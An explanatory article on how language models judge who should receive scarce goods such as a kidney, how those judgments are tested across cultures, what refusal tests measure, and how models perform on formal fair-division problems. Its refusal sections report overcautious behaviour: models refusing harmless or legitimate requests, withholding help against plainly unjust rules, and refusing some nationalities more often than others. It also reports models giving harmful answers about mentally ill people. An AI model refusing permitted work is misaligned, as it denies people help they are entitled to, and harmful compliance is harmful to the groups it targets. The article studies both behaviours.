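# How language models judge who gets scarce resources, and how those judgments are tested across cultures

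## Scarce resources, principles of fairness and how a model is asked

An allocation dilemma arises when there is too little of something for everyone with a claim to it. Societies have long relied on doctors, committees, waiting lists and draws to decide who gets scarce resources such as donated organs, intensive-care beds, pandemic vaccines and subsidised housing. People can now also ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, who should get them. An answer that picks a recipient contains a value judgment, meaning a choice or rating that ranks competing moral claims and that facts alone cannot settle. Researchers have begun to measure which claims these judgments favour, whether they change with the wording of the question, and how they compare with the judgments of people in different countries.

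In a hypothetical case, two patients could both receive the same donated kidney. Patient A is 35, drank heavily for years before falling ill, and joined the waiting list first. A would live about two more years on dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood, or about 25 with the kidney. Patient B is 60, never drank, and works as a nurse. B would die within weeks on dialysis but would live about 12 more years with the kidney. Two doctors could accept all these figures and still disagree, one choosing A because A would gain more years and the other choosing B because B would die sooner without the kidney. Further test results would not settle the disagreement, because neither doctor is wrong about the medicine.

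Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) write in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* that "There are no value-free medical criteria for allocation." How long a patient will live after a transplant is a biomedical fact, but treating a longer life expectancy as a stronger claim is a value judgment, and calling it "medical need" hides that.

### The principles and their answers

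Persad and colleagues examine eight simple principles. Applied to patients A and B, the principles split as follows.

| Principle | Who gets the kidney | Persad and colleagues' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | A or B, with equal chances | Use |
| First come, first served | A | Reject |
| Sickest first | B | Reject |
| Youngest first | A | Use |
| Most lives saved | A tie: one kidney, one life | Use |
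| Most years of life saved | A | Use |
| Future usefulness to others | B, if nurses are scarce | Use only in some public health emergencies |
| Reward for past conduct or sacrifice | B | Use only for irreplaceable people who suffered serious losses |

Nobody can split a kidney, so treating people equally has to mean giving them equal chances. A lottery does that quickly, needs little information and is hard to corrupt. But it ignores how much each person would benefit, so someone who would gain four months has the same chance as someone who would gain 40 years. Many studies of language models offer a lottery as one of the possible answers, and a model that picks it has made a judgment rather than refused to answer. Persad and colleagues reject first come, first served, which can look like a natural lottery, because it favors well-off people, who hear about treatments sooner, travel faster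 and sometimes join several waiting lists.

Giving priority to the worst off could favor either patient here, because B is worse off today but A is worse off over a whole life, having lived 25 fewer years. Persad and colleagues side with the whole-life view. Choosing B because B is sicker assumes that another kidney will become available for A in time, and if the shortage is permanent, giving A that later kidney means another patient goes without. They also reject strict youngest-first allocation, because it would place a two-month-old ahead of a 20-year-old.

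The best-known argument for attending to the worst off comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1999), first published in 1971. Under his "difference principle", social and economic inequalities must work to the greatest expected benefit of the least advantaged. Other writers have drawn from it a rule for dividing goods, usually called maximin, under which the best division is the one that leaves the worst-off person as well off as possible. When length of life is the measure, maximin favours A. If A gets the kidney, both patients die at about 60. If B gets it, B lives to 72 but A dies at 37, about 23 years earlier than with the kidney.

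Rawls meant his principle for a society's major institutions, not for this use, and he kept the word maximin for a rule about choosing under uncertainty. He considered whether, in the abstract, one way of dividing a given stock among known individuals is better than another, and wrote that "there is simply no answer to this question." *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation* (Gibson, 2021) defends that restriction against the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö. Tännsjö applies maximin to individual patients because he thinks Rawls's own reasoning demands it: one person's gain cannot make up for another's loss. Gibson replies that this idea alone does not yield the difference principle, which sets fair terms among people who produce things together. Two strangers waiting for a kidney did not produce it. So when a study labels a model's division "Rawlsian", the label means only that the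 division fits maximin.

Utilitarians want the greatest total benefit, so they would give the kidney to A. The two patients would then live about 25 more years between them, compared with about 14 if B received it, including A's two years on dialysis. The usual objection is that maximizing the total doesn't take into account who gets what. Persad and colleagues find it unclear whether to save one 20-year-old with 60 years ahead or three 70-year-olds with ten years each, and they consider both the number of lives and the number of years relevant but insufficient.

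Desert favours B, who did nothing to cause the illness. Persad and colleagues place this idea under reciprocity, alongside priority for past organ donors, and worry that establishing who had lived healthily would require intrusive and demeaning inquiries. Social usefulness also favours B, who is a nurse, but it has the worst record in practice. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle rationed dialysis partly by "social worth" and favoured parents and church-goers. Critics objected that the region was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with kidney failure."

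No principle on the list is sufficient alone, so Persad and colleagues combine several into the complete lives system, which gives the best chances to people between roughly 15 and 40 and also weighs prognosis. It would favour A. They answer the charge of age discrimination by noting that everyone who is 65 was once 25, whereas people do not pass through different races or sexes in the same way. The system offers little support for the view that A forfeited some claim by drinking.

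*On Dividing Justly* (Yaari and Bar-Hillel, 1984) showed that the reason for a claim matters as well as its size. Young people were asked to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between Jones and Smith. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of a vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 from each fruit of either kind. Of 163 respondents, 82% chose the maximin division, which gives Jones eight grapefruit and Smith everything else, leaving each man with 800 milligrams. Only 2% gave Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, although this produces the most vitamin in total (1,800 milligrams against 1,600).

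Yaari and Bar-Hillel then used the same numbers to describe how much Jones and Smith would pay for the fruits, which they now simply liked. Support for the maximin split fell to 28%, and 35% chose the split with the highest total. Even when the fruits met a need, support for equality fell to 38% if Smith's body could extract only 9.1 milligrams of the vitamin per fruit, so that equal vitamins would leave Jones with two grapefruit. A test that gives a model only the quantities therefore leaves out whether people need the goods or just like them, which affects how people choose to divide them.

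### Putting the question to a model

Researchers question a model through a prompt, the text to which it responds. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses an almost minimal prompt, consisting of two numbered situations, a request to choose the morally worse one, and an instruction to reply with only a number. This is a forced choice, meaning the model must pick one of the listed options. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models forced choices between two patient profiles, and in a separate experiment added a coin flip to the options.

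A model can give different answers to the same prompt. It computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software then draws one at random. A setting called temperature, *T*, adjusts the probabilities before the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If a model gives "A" a probability of 80% and "B" 20%, a temperature of 1 leaves those probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 94% and 6%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 67% and 33%. At temperatures close to zero, the model almost always answers "A".

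Researchers ask a model the same question repeatedly because one answer may be a fluke. Dickerson and colleagues ran their set of 14 kidney choices 60 times per model at temperature 1, and Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, posed each of their division problems 100 times. Sixty runs show how strongly one model favors an answer, so they can't replace a survey of sixty people, which shows how much people disagree. A model that names A in half its runs and B in the rest is giving different users different answers. This isn't as fair as a lottery because, as Rawls observed, a fair procedure makes its outcome fair only when someone actually carries it out.

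Forced choices are easy to count, and *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) favours them as more stable and better at telling models apart. But they can also make a model appear to have a preference when it has none. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare values in the abstract and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Those two answers made up between 48% and 100% of each model's replies. The distortion from forced choices is hard to correct because the findings that *GYROval* (2026) reviews differ even on its direction.

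A rating scale can record differences of degree that a simple choice cannot. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, had models rate from 1 to 5 whether a patient was responsible for a harmful habit, for the illness and for missing out on treatment. The models then chose whether to give the treatment to one patient, give it to the other or decide at random, so blame was measured separately from the final decision.

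Free-text answers come closest to how people use chatbots, but they have to be scored. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) gave models scenarios in which a government restricts a right, and collected both ratings and written paragraphs. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the paragraphs on the same five-point scale. The scale is imprecise. Two people who scored 100 of the paragraphs agreed exactly on 56% and came within a point of each other on 95%. In a small comparison with four human annotators, no model's ratings differed significantly from the people's, but the free-text answers of nine out of eleven models did. Four annotators are too few to represent people in general, but a researcher who had collected only ratings would have found no significant difference.

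Researchers can also vary a model's persona and whether it reasons before answering. A persona is an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person. Samway and colleagues told models to be staunch defenders of individual rights in one condition and of government authority in another. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and some models let the user switch this on or off. Hosseini and colleagues tested seven of their twelve models with and without reasoning.

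Because there are so many settings to choose from, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) offers a sensible minimum standard: an apparent difference in values means nothing if an equivalent question format would reverse it.

### What a good answer would be

A researcher can test a model's verdict against a formal principle of fairness. One such principle is envy-freeness, which means that nobody prefers another person's share to their own. If everyone's valuations are known, the researcher can calculate exactly whether a division is envy-free. But someone first has to choose the principle, and Hosseini and Khanna acknowledge that no fairness axiom is universally accepted.

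Researchers can avoid that choice by using a human baseline, which compares the model's answers with those a particular group of people gave to the same question. Dickerson and colleagues do this because kidney cases often have no single correct answer, and they think a model should also reflect how much human opinion varies. Other researchers grade the model's reasons. A model may pick the patient most people would pick but cite something irrelevant, so philosophers distinguish moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that matter morally. The same answer can meet one standard and fail another, as when giving Jones all the grapefruit satisfies the utilitarian formula perfectly but matches only 2% of respondents.

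Measuring how often a model agrees with a majority shows how similar their judgments are, but not whether the majority is right. A model trained to agree with the Seattle committee, for example, would have favoured church-goers. Rawls did not count judgments as evidence if people made them hesitantly, in fear or with something to gain. He expected the remaining judgments to change as a person weighed them against rival theories, a process that ends in what he called reflective equilibrium. Surveys record people's judgments before they have gone through this process. Yaari and Bar-Hillel give popular judgment much more weight, arguing that a theory of justice must be tested against people's moral intuitions as other theories are tested against evidence. But they too accept that at some point one must keep the theory and reject the judgments.

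Public opinion matters for a different reason to anyone who runs a transplant programme. Persad and colleagues hold that an allocation system needs legitimacy, which requires people to accept its decisions as fair. A hospital therefore has reason to care how far a model's judgments differ from its patients' views, even if those views are mistaken.

### What "across cultures" can mean

The place determines whose views a model's judgments should be compared with, but studies use one phrase for separate things. One is the input language, which is the language the dilemma is written in. Samway and colleagues translated 144 English scenarios into seven other languages and called the actor "the government" in all of them, so they varied the language without naming a different country.

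Prompts can also vary the society in which the case takes place or for which the model should answer. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a cross-national survey of values. Most of the models' answers were closest to those from the United States when the prompt named no country. Naming a country moved the answers of seven of the eight models towards that country's. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) treats naming a culture and changing the prompt's language as two distinct methods, and they should be recorded separately.

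The remaining sense concerns the people whose answers serve as the baseline. *CuBEs* (2026) has annotators from different cultures judge whether a model shows a given behaviour, and looks for an automated judge that agrees with the majority of them. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with national survey results, using only English prompts. It describes the match as a proxy for cultural alignment, not a full measure of cultural understanding.

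A researcher could describe the two kidney patients in Japanese, place them in a hospital in Lagos and compare the model's verdict with answers from Americans, mixing three societies in one test. Translating a prompt but keeping an American baseline creates a similar mismatch. Language is also a poor stand-in for a society, because a prompt in Spanish might come from Madrid, Lima or Los Angeles, where people may disagree about who should get the kidney.

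## What refusal and compliance tests measure and what they miss

Much of the testing that AI companies do before releasing a model concerns refusal, which is when the model declines to answer a question. A refusal test is one kind of compliance test, which checks whether a response obeys a written policy or avoids forbidden content. Such tests can show that a model will explain how to gut a fish and won't help someone plan an attack, but not which patient it would choose to receive a kidney.

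### How a refusal test works

A tester needs both harmful prompts that the model should decline and harmless look-alikes that it should answer. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless prompts that use the vocabulary of harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). It also contains 200 harmful counterparts, made by changing a few words, such as a question about killing a person. Without the harmful set, a model that complied with everything would get a perfect score.

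Röttger and colleagues read every response and labelled it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. Any direct attempt to answer counted as full compliance, even if the answer was inaccurate or irrelevant. Llama 2, run with Meta's original instructions, fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. For example, it would not explain how to kill an opponent in a video game. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the prompts.

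*HarmBench* (2024) focused on harmful requests, testing 33 models against 18 methods of getting them to comply. It replaced human readers with a classifier, a model that labels responses automatically. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026), HarmBench's developers trained the classifier to approximate human judgments.

Researchers still use XSTest, but now alongside much larger sets of prompts, and some report both kinds of error together. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, collected 7.1 million responses from 21 models that anyone can download. Two of those models also acted as judges, labelling each response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The labels give two error rates:

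- Over-refusal rate = refusals of harmless prompts ÷ all harmless prompts
- Harmful compliance rate = unsafe responses to harmful prompts ÷ all harmful prompts

Across the 21 models, refusal rates were almost uncorrelated with rates of compliance with harmful requests (r = −0.03), so knowing how often a model refuses barely helps predict how often it complies with harmful requests. For example, the two rates were far apart for four of the models on OR-Bench, one of the prompt sets.

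| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Refusal rates also vary widely among newer models. In *RefusalBench* (2026), they ranged from 0.6% to 94.9% on identical prompts about biology research, and three models refused more than half of the prompts that described legitimate research. Some graders now record how severe a refusal is. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a scale from 1 (a direct answer) to 5 (a response that refuses even safe related requests or scolds the user).

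Developers also publish results for both errors. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber-related coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had improved on both errors. Some scores are close to perfect. An unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 8*, reports that the model refused 0.06% of harmless requests and responded harmlessly to 97.84% of prohibited ones.

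### From refusing to answering safely

OpenAI used to train its models to judge the user's intent behind a risky request and then either comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two prompts requesting the same technical details about igniting a material common in fireworks. OpenAI's o3 answered the neutrally worded prompt in full and flatly refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

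The newer method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, evaluates the response instead of the user's intent. The model learns to give a direct answer, a limited answer without dangerous detail, or a refusal that suggests alternatives. During training, each response to a safety-related prompt gets a reward *r* = *h* × *s*, where *h* is its helpfulness and *s* its safety, both between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe response gets 0, however helpful it is. Among perfectly safe responses, one with a helpfulness of 0.8 gets 0.8, and a curt refusal with a helpfulness of 0.1 gets 0.1.

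Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in whether they were taught to refuse or to give safe completions. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Yuan and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they say describes a similar preference for responses that follow policy and are more helpful. OpenAI's training still rewards refusals, but other safe responses can now earn a high reward too.

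This change makes models more useful, but it doesn't settle what they should recommend when people compete for a scarce resource. Two responses that name different recipients can earn the same reward unless the safety policy contains a rule about who should get the resource.

### Two passing answers and one kidney

Suppose a transplant committee describes two patients to two models and asks each model which patient should get the only kidney. The first model chooses the younger patient, and the second chooses the sicker one. A grader would label both responses as safe compliance because they answer a legitimate question without insulting anyone or giving dangerous instructions.

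Suppose a test contained 200 prompts, each asking which of two patients should get a kidney. One model could choose the younger patient every time and another the older. Both would have an over-refusal rate of zero, even though they disagreed on every prompt. A model that always recommended a lottery would also score zero, as would one that always chose the patient named first.

A tester could add a rule to the policy, such as a ban on considering age, and fail any response that broke it. But whoever writes that rule has already made the value judgment. The test then measures how well models follow the rule and provides no evidence that the rule is right.

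### Testing the written policy itself

Written policies can also contradict themselves or leave a choice open. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases on a large scale. They took 3,307 values previously identified in real conversations with Claude and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three models then wrote user requests in which serving one value meant giving up some of the other, along with variants that favoured one value or the other. This produced more than 410,000 usable scenarios, about 300,000 of which differed enough from one another to draw different behaviour from models.

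Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each value in a scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a range of possible answers, from one that strongly opposed the value (0) to one that strongly favoured it (6). An automated grader matched every response to the closest point on that scale. Zhang and colleagues then calculated disagreement as the larger of two standard deviations:

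*D* = max(SD of the scores on value 1, SD of the scores on value 2)

The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. Suppose a request sets need against efficiency, and twelve models respond. On need, six score 6 and six score 2, so the standard deviation is 2. On efficiency, six score 3 and six score 4, so it is 0.5. *D* is the larger of the two, 2, which is above the threshold of 1.5 that Zhang and colleagues used for high disagreement. More than 70,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

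Zhang and colleagues tested whether disagreement pointed to faults in a policy. They used the five OpenAI models in the group because OpenAI had published a detailed specification of how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each response against the whole specification. A response failed if most of the graders called it non-compliant or could not tell.

All five models failed together in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. The figure rose from 0.7% at the lowest level of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest. Zhang and colleagues summarise these comparisons by saying that violations are 5 to 13 times as frequent where models disagree. When five quite different responses all break the rules, the problem is probably the rules. In one scenario, helping the user broke a safety restriction, and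 refusing broke the instruction to assume good intentions.

The scenarios that every model passed matter more for allocation. All five OpenAI models passed in 17.9% of the scenarios where they disagreed strongly. In one, a user in danger wanted instructions for building a self-defence tool, and every model declined to explain how to make a gun from household items. The graders passed every response, although some suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered nothing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such checks can miss large differences in response quality.

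Another of their examples is closer to dividing scarce goods. A user wanted advice on charging different prices in regions with different incomes. One response stressed social equity and the other stressed the market. The graders failed both for not being objective, which doesn't help a company decide which pricing policy is fairer. Knowing who developed the model wouldn't help much either. OpenAI's models tended to emphasise efficiency and Anthropic's ethical responsibility, but the models showed no clear pattern by developer on social equity and justice.

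The graders also often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters, was only 0.42, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When one user wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, o3 passed the response because everything in it was true, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it for what it left out. The results also depend heavily on the grading rule. At the highest level of disagreement, all five models failed in 9.7% of scenarios by majority vote, but in 49.4% if one grader's objection was enough to fail a response. The link between disagreement and failure is therefore better supported than any particular failure rate.

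### Refusing to help with unjust rules

XSTest and similar tests count a refusal as a mistake only when the request is harmless. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) studies requests for help breaking rules that don't deserve obedience. For example, a user might want help getting round a housing policy that discriminates against families. A refusal supports the landlord's decision about who may have the home, but a standard refusal test could count it as correct.

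Pattison and colleagues used a model to generate 1,290 cases involving 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords. In most cases, the authority was illegitimate, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone had applied it unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. The rest were controls with fair rules. In the non-control cases, the 18 model configurations gave no usable help in 14,650 of 19,430 responses (75.4%). These included flat refusals and responses that offered sympathy or general information but not what the user needed.

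The models distinguished between rules to some extent, helping people evade 24.6% of the bad rules and 4.2% of the fair ones. Dangerous content only partly explains why models withheld help, since they still did so in 59.6% of the bad-rule cases that required no dangerous knowledge. They discussed what was wrong with the rule in 57.5% of their responses about bad rules, but often refused anyway. The 57.5% figure is probably too high, since the AI judge credited models with this discussion more often than human reviewers did.

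Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of the requests about bad rules, more than any other model, but it also helped people evade fair rules in 33.5% of cases, so refusing less often did not mean judging better. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that the decision to refuse is largely separate from moral judgment in open-weight models, although model families differ.

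Some of this caution may be justified because a chatbot gets only one side of a dispute, and a tenant may leave out the landlord's reason for a rule. Pattison and colleagues removed cases in which a reasonable person might defend the rule, so their results concern obvious injustices described accurately. They do not show how often a model should help when the facts are uncertain or people disagree about the rule.

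### Where refusal tests and refusals are useful

A refusal test uses fixed prompts and automatic labels, so a developer can easily repeat it for every new version of a model. It also finds harms that a set of kidney dilemmas would miss. Al Hasan and Biswas report that a DeepSeek model, when asked which of two lists of insults best described mentally ill people, picked one. Airavata gave harmful responses to 8.99% of prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group and model in their study. A hospital would want to know this even if Airavata's choices between patients were faultless.

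Developers run some fairness tests that don't depend on refusals. Anthropic gives Claude 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics. The requests in each pair are for the same thing but are written from opposite political perspectives. The results show whether Claude treats the two sides alike, but not how it would divide a scarce resource between them.

Declining to decide who lives may also be the right response in some roles. A hospital's appointment chatbot has no authority to allocate organs, may lack the relevant records and can't answer to a patient who wants to appeal. Persad and colleagues' point about legitimacy applies here, because patients need to accept the process as fair. The same refusal could be unhelpful to a philosophy student or to a transplant committee that wants a recommendation to debate, so a test that gives each prompt one correct label needs to specify the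 model's role. Because refusing leaves the organ unallocated, it is a good response only if someone better placed will make the decision.

### When studies leave refusals out

Researchers who study value judgments often drop refusals before analysing the results. This can distort their findings unless the model refuses rarely and at random. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 kidney cases and chooses the younger patient in 42 of the other 70. A researcher who drops the refusals will report that it favours the younger patient 60% of the time. If the model had answered every case, the figure could have been from 42% to 72%.

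Refusals often follow a pattern. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) reports that some models declined to answer highly ambiguous moral scenarios even when the prompt gave clear rules for answering. A study that dropped those responses would lose some of the hard cases it set out to examine.

Models may also refuse more often when a prompt concerns a particular group. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, gave three small models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. One set covered practical decisions, including housing assistance and the allocation of community resources. In that set, Llama 3.1 refused 58 of the 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of the 60 about Americans, while the other two models refused none. Excluding refusals from the analysis would have hidden this difference.

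None of the seven automated tools that Kashif and colleagues tried identified the unequal refusals, even when the refusals were kept and scored for bias. One tool, which used Llama 3.1 as a judge, flagged responses about North Koreans as biased 6.19 times as often as responses about Americans when refusals were left out. Including them reduced the ratio to 4.88, because the judge rated most refusals as unbiased. Counting refusals therefore made North Koreans appear to face less bias, even though Llama refused them more often. Each tool scores one response at a time, and a polite refusal can seem unbiased by itself, so finding the disparity requires comparing refusal rates across groups.

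Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates for each group alongside the bias scores. Their finding comes from one small model, but *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that refusal rates also differed between groups in larger models. Mexicans were among the three nationalities with the highest refusal rates in every model, while Americans, Canadians and French people consistently had some of the lowest.

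Refusals can distort comparisons between personas too. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, people choose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) reports that Llama 2 gave a valid answer to 93% of such dilemmas with no persona, 17% with a female persona and 11% with a male one. An apparent difference between the personas' values might only reflect which dilemmas each one answered.

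Some studies exclude entire models, so their results describe only models that usually give usable answers. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) left out every Llama 2 model and two Falcon models because so many of their responses were unusable. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) dropped four models that refused more than 25% of the questions in a Swiss voting questionnaire. Refusal rates can also depend on a prompt's wording. On Swiss referendum questions, Gemini refused 98% of brief German prompts but only 13% of those that gave the full context.

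Researchers need to identify refusals correctly before deciding what to do with them. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) notes that many apparent refusals were answers in the wrong format. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, 118 of the 121 responses flagged as refusals from one Gemini model discussed the moral question but declined to answer it with a number. Refusal rates can also depend on the model's settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused none of 480 prompts about two veterinary dilemmas with a fixed reasoning budget, but it refused nearly all of them under two other settings.

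Leaving out refusals has little effect on an overall average when they are rare. They made up 1.29% of the planned observations in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), though they could still matter if most came from one language. *GYROval* excludes refusals from its main analysis but counts them for each model and condition. Another analysis replaces each refusal with the most common answer to the same item. Together with other variations, this gives 48 versions of the analysis. Filling in the most common answer assumes that the missing responses would have followed the majority, so a stricter check would also fill in the opposite answer and test whether the conclusion holds.

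## Experiments with formally defined fair shares

An estate or a box of relief supplies can be divided among several people, unlike a kidney. Several research groups have used envy-freeness and other formal criteria to test how models handle such goods. The models sometimes divide the goods among other people and sometimes receive a share and judge it.

### Six criteria and three weaker versions

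Suppose *n* people divide a set of goods *M*. Let vᵢ(S) be the value that person *i* places on a set of goods S, and let Sᵢ be the share that *i* receives. The studies below that involve goods assume that values add up, so two goods worth 20 and 35 are worth 55 together.

| Criterion | A division meets it if | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Envy-freeness | nobody prefers another person's share to their own | vᵢ(Sᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Sⱼ) for all *i* and *j* |
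| Proportionality | everyone gets at least 1/*n* of what they think all the goods are worth | vᵢ(Sᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(M)/*n* for all *i* |
| Equitability | the gap between the best-off and worst-off person is as small as possible | minimise (max vᵢ(Sᵢ) − min vᵢ(Sᵢ)) |
| Rawlsian maximin | the worst-off person gets as much as possible | maximise min vᵢ(Sᵢ) |
| Total welfare | the sum of everyone's values is as large as possible | maximise Σ vᵢ(Sᵢ) |
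| Pareto optimality | no other division gives someone more without giving someone else less | no division T has vᵢ(Tᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Sᵢ) for all *i* and > for at least one |

A researcher can check for envy or proportionality by comparing only numbers from the same person. Equitability, maximin and total welfare require comparisons between people, so they assume that a given value, such as 45, means the same for everyone.

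Hosseini and Khanna built a small problem in which these criteria conflict. Person 1 values goods X, Y and Z at 45, 20 and 35, and Person 2 values them at 35, 40 and 25. The planner can't split a good but may throw one away. The paper lists five possible divisions.

| Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Thrown away | Values | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | Z | 45 and 40 | Envy-freeness |
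| Z | X | Y | 35 and 35 | Equitability |
| X | Y and Z | Nothing | 45 and 65 | Maximin, Pareto optimality |
| X and Z | Y | Nothing | 80 and 40 | Total welfare, Pareto optimality |
| Z | Y | X | 35 and 40 | Envy-freeness |

If Person 1 gets X and Person 2 gets Y, neither wants to trade, but Z goes to waste. Giving Z to Person 1 and X to Person 2 leaves both with 35, although Person 1 would rather have X. Discarding all three goods would also leave them equal. If Person 1 gets X and Person 2 gets both Y and Z, the worst-off person has 45, the highest possible minimum, but Person 1 values Y and Z together at 55 and envies Person 2. Giving each good to the person who values it most produces the highest total, 120, but Person 2 gets only 40 and envies Person 1's share, which Person 2 values at 60. Giving Z to Person 1 and Y to Person 2 is envy-free, but replacing Z with X would give Person 1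 ten more and take nothing from Person 2.

No division outside the list would meet every criterion either. Each person values the three goods at 100 in total, so if the planner hands out all three, both people must get at least 50 for neither to feel envy. None of the eight ways of doing this achieves that. Any envy-free division therefore wastes something, and a division that wastes a good somebody wants can't be Pareto optimal. Proportionality is also impossible here because it requires each person to get at least 50.

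Because such conflicts are common when goods are indivisible, researchers also use three weaker criteria:

- **Envy-freeness up to one good (EF1):** any envy would disappear if one good were missing from the other person's share. For some good *g* in Sⱼ, vᵢ(Sᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Sⱼ without *g*).
- **Proportionality up to one good (PROP1):** one more good would bring the person up to a proportional share. For some *g* outside Sᵢ, vᵢ(Sᵢ with *g*) ≥ vᵢ(M)/*n*.
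- **Maximin share:** everyone gets at least as much as they could guarantee themselves by sorting the goods into *n* piles and taking the worst pile. The threshold is the largest possible value of the worst pile.

Person 1 would put X in one pile and Y and Z in the other, for a maximin share of 45. Person 2 would separate Y from X and Z, for a maximin share of 40. Both of the listed divisions that use every good meet all three weaker criteria, so these criteria don't settle whether Person 2 should get 65 or 40. They help even less with a single kidney. EF1 permits giving it to either patient, because the other patient's envy would disappear if the kidney were removed from the recipient's share.

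Among the weaker criteria, a planner can always satisfy EF1 but may have no way to give everyone their maximin share, as Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) note in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*.

### Writing a division and choosing one from a menu

For their main experiment, Hosseini and Khanna used ten problems from a 2007 questionnaire in which Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe asked people to divide goods fairly. Hosseini and Khanna gave each model every problem 100 times, testing GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Much stronger models have since superseded all four, so the percentages apply to an earlier generation.

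People proposed an equitable division in 30.7% of their answers, compared with 6.5% to 8.5% for the models. In one problem, a planner could give each of three recipients goods worth exactly 45 to that recipient. People proposed this division 32.6% of the time, GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did.

The models' answers aren't necessarily unfair, though. Another division of the same goods, which gave the three people 48, 60 and 52, is envy-free and better for all of them than 45 each. It was the most common answer from GPT-4o (43%) and Claude (57%), and 28.1% of human respondents proposed it too. Llama's most common answer (69%) is harder to defend because it left one person with 20 and another with 97.

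The models also rarely used money to equalize outcomes. In one problem, the planner had three goods and five units of money. Handing out the goods in the obvious way left the recipients with 45, 40 and 45, so giving all the money to the person with 40 made them equal. This was the choice of 55.1% of people, but GPT-4o made it in 8% of its answers, Gemini in 2%, and Claude and Llama in none. In a simpler problem, two people both valued one good at 60 and another at 40, and there were 50 units of money to share. Giving 15 to the person with the better good and 35 to the other would leave both with 75. Claude, Llama and Gemini split the money equally, which left one person with 85 and the other with 65.

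GPT-4o and Claude changed their choices greatly when they could pick from a menu of four or five finished divisions. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal division more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude picked it more than 70% of the time in four of them. Llama and Gemini still almost never picked it.

In a problem with six goods, the prompt told the models to give everyone exactly the same value. GPT-4o succeeded in 3 of 100 attempts and Claude in none. Yet both chose the equal division more than 80% of the time when it appeared on a menu, even without an instruction to equalise. This suggests that the models failed to write equal divisions at least partly because they didn't find them. Their explanations are consistent with this, since they often handed out goods one at a time to people who valued them highly, a method that rarely leads to equal shares. A researcher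 who only asked GPT-4o to write divisions could have concluded that it ignores inequality, while one who only used menus could have concluded that it prioritises equality over almost everything else.

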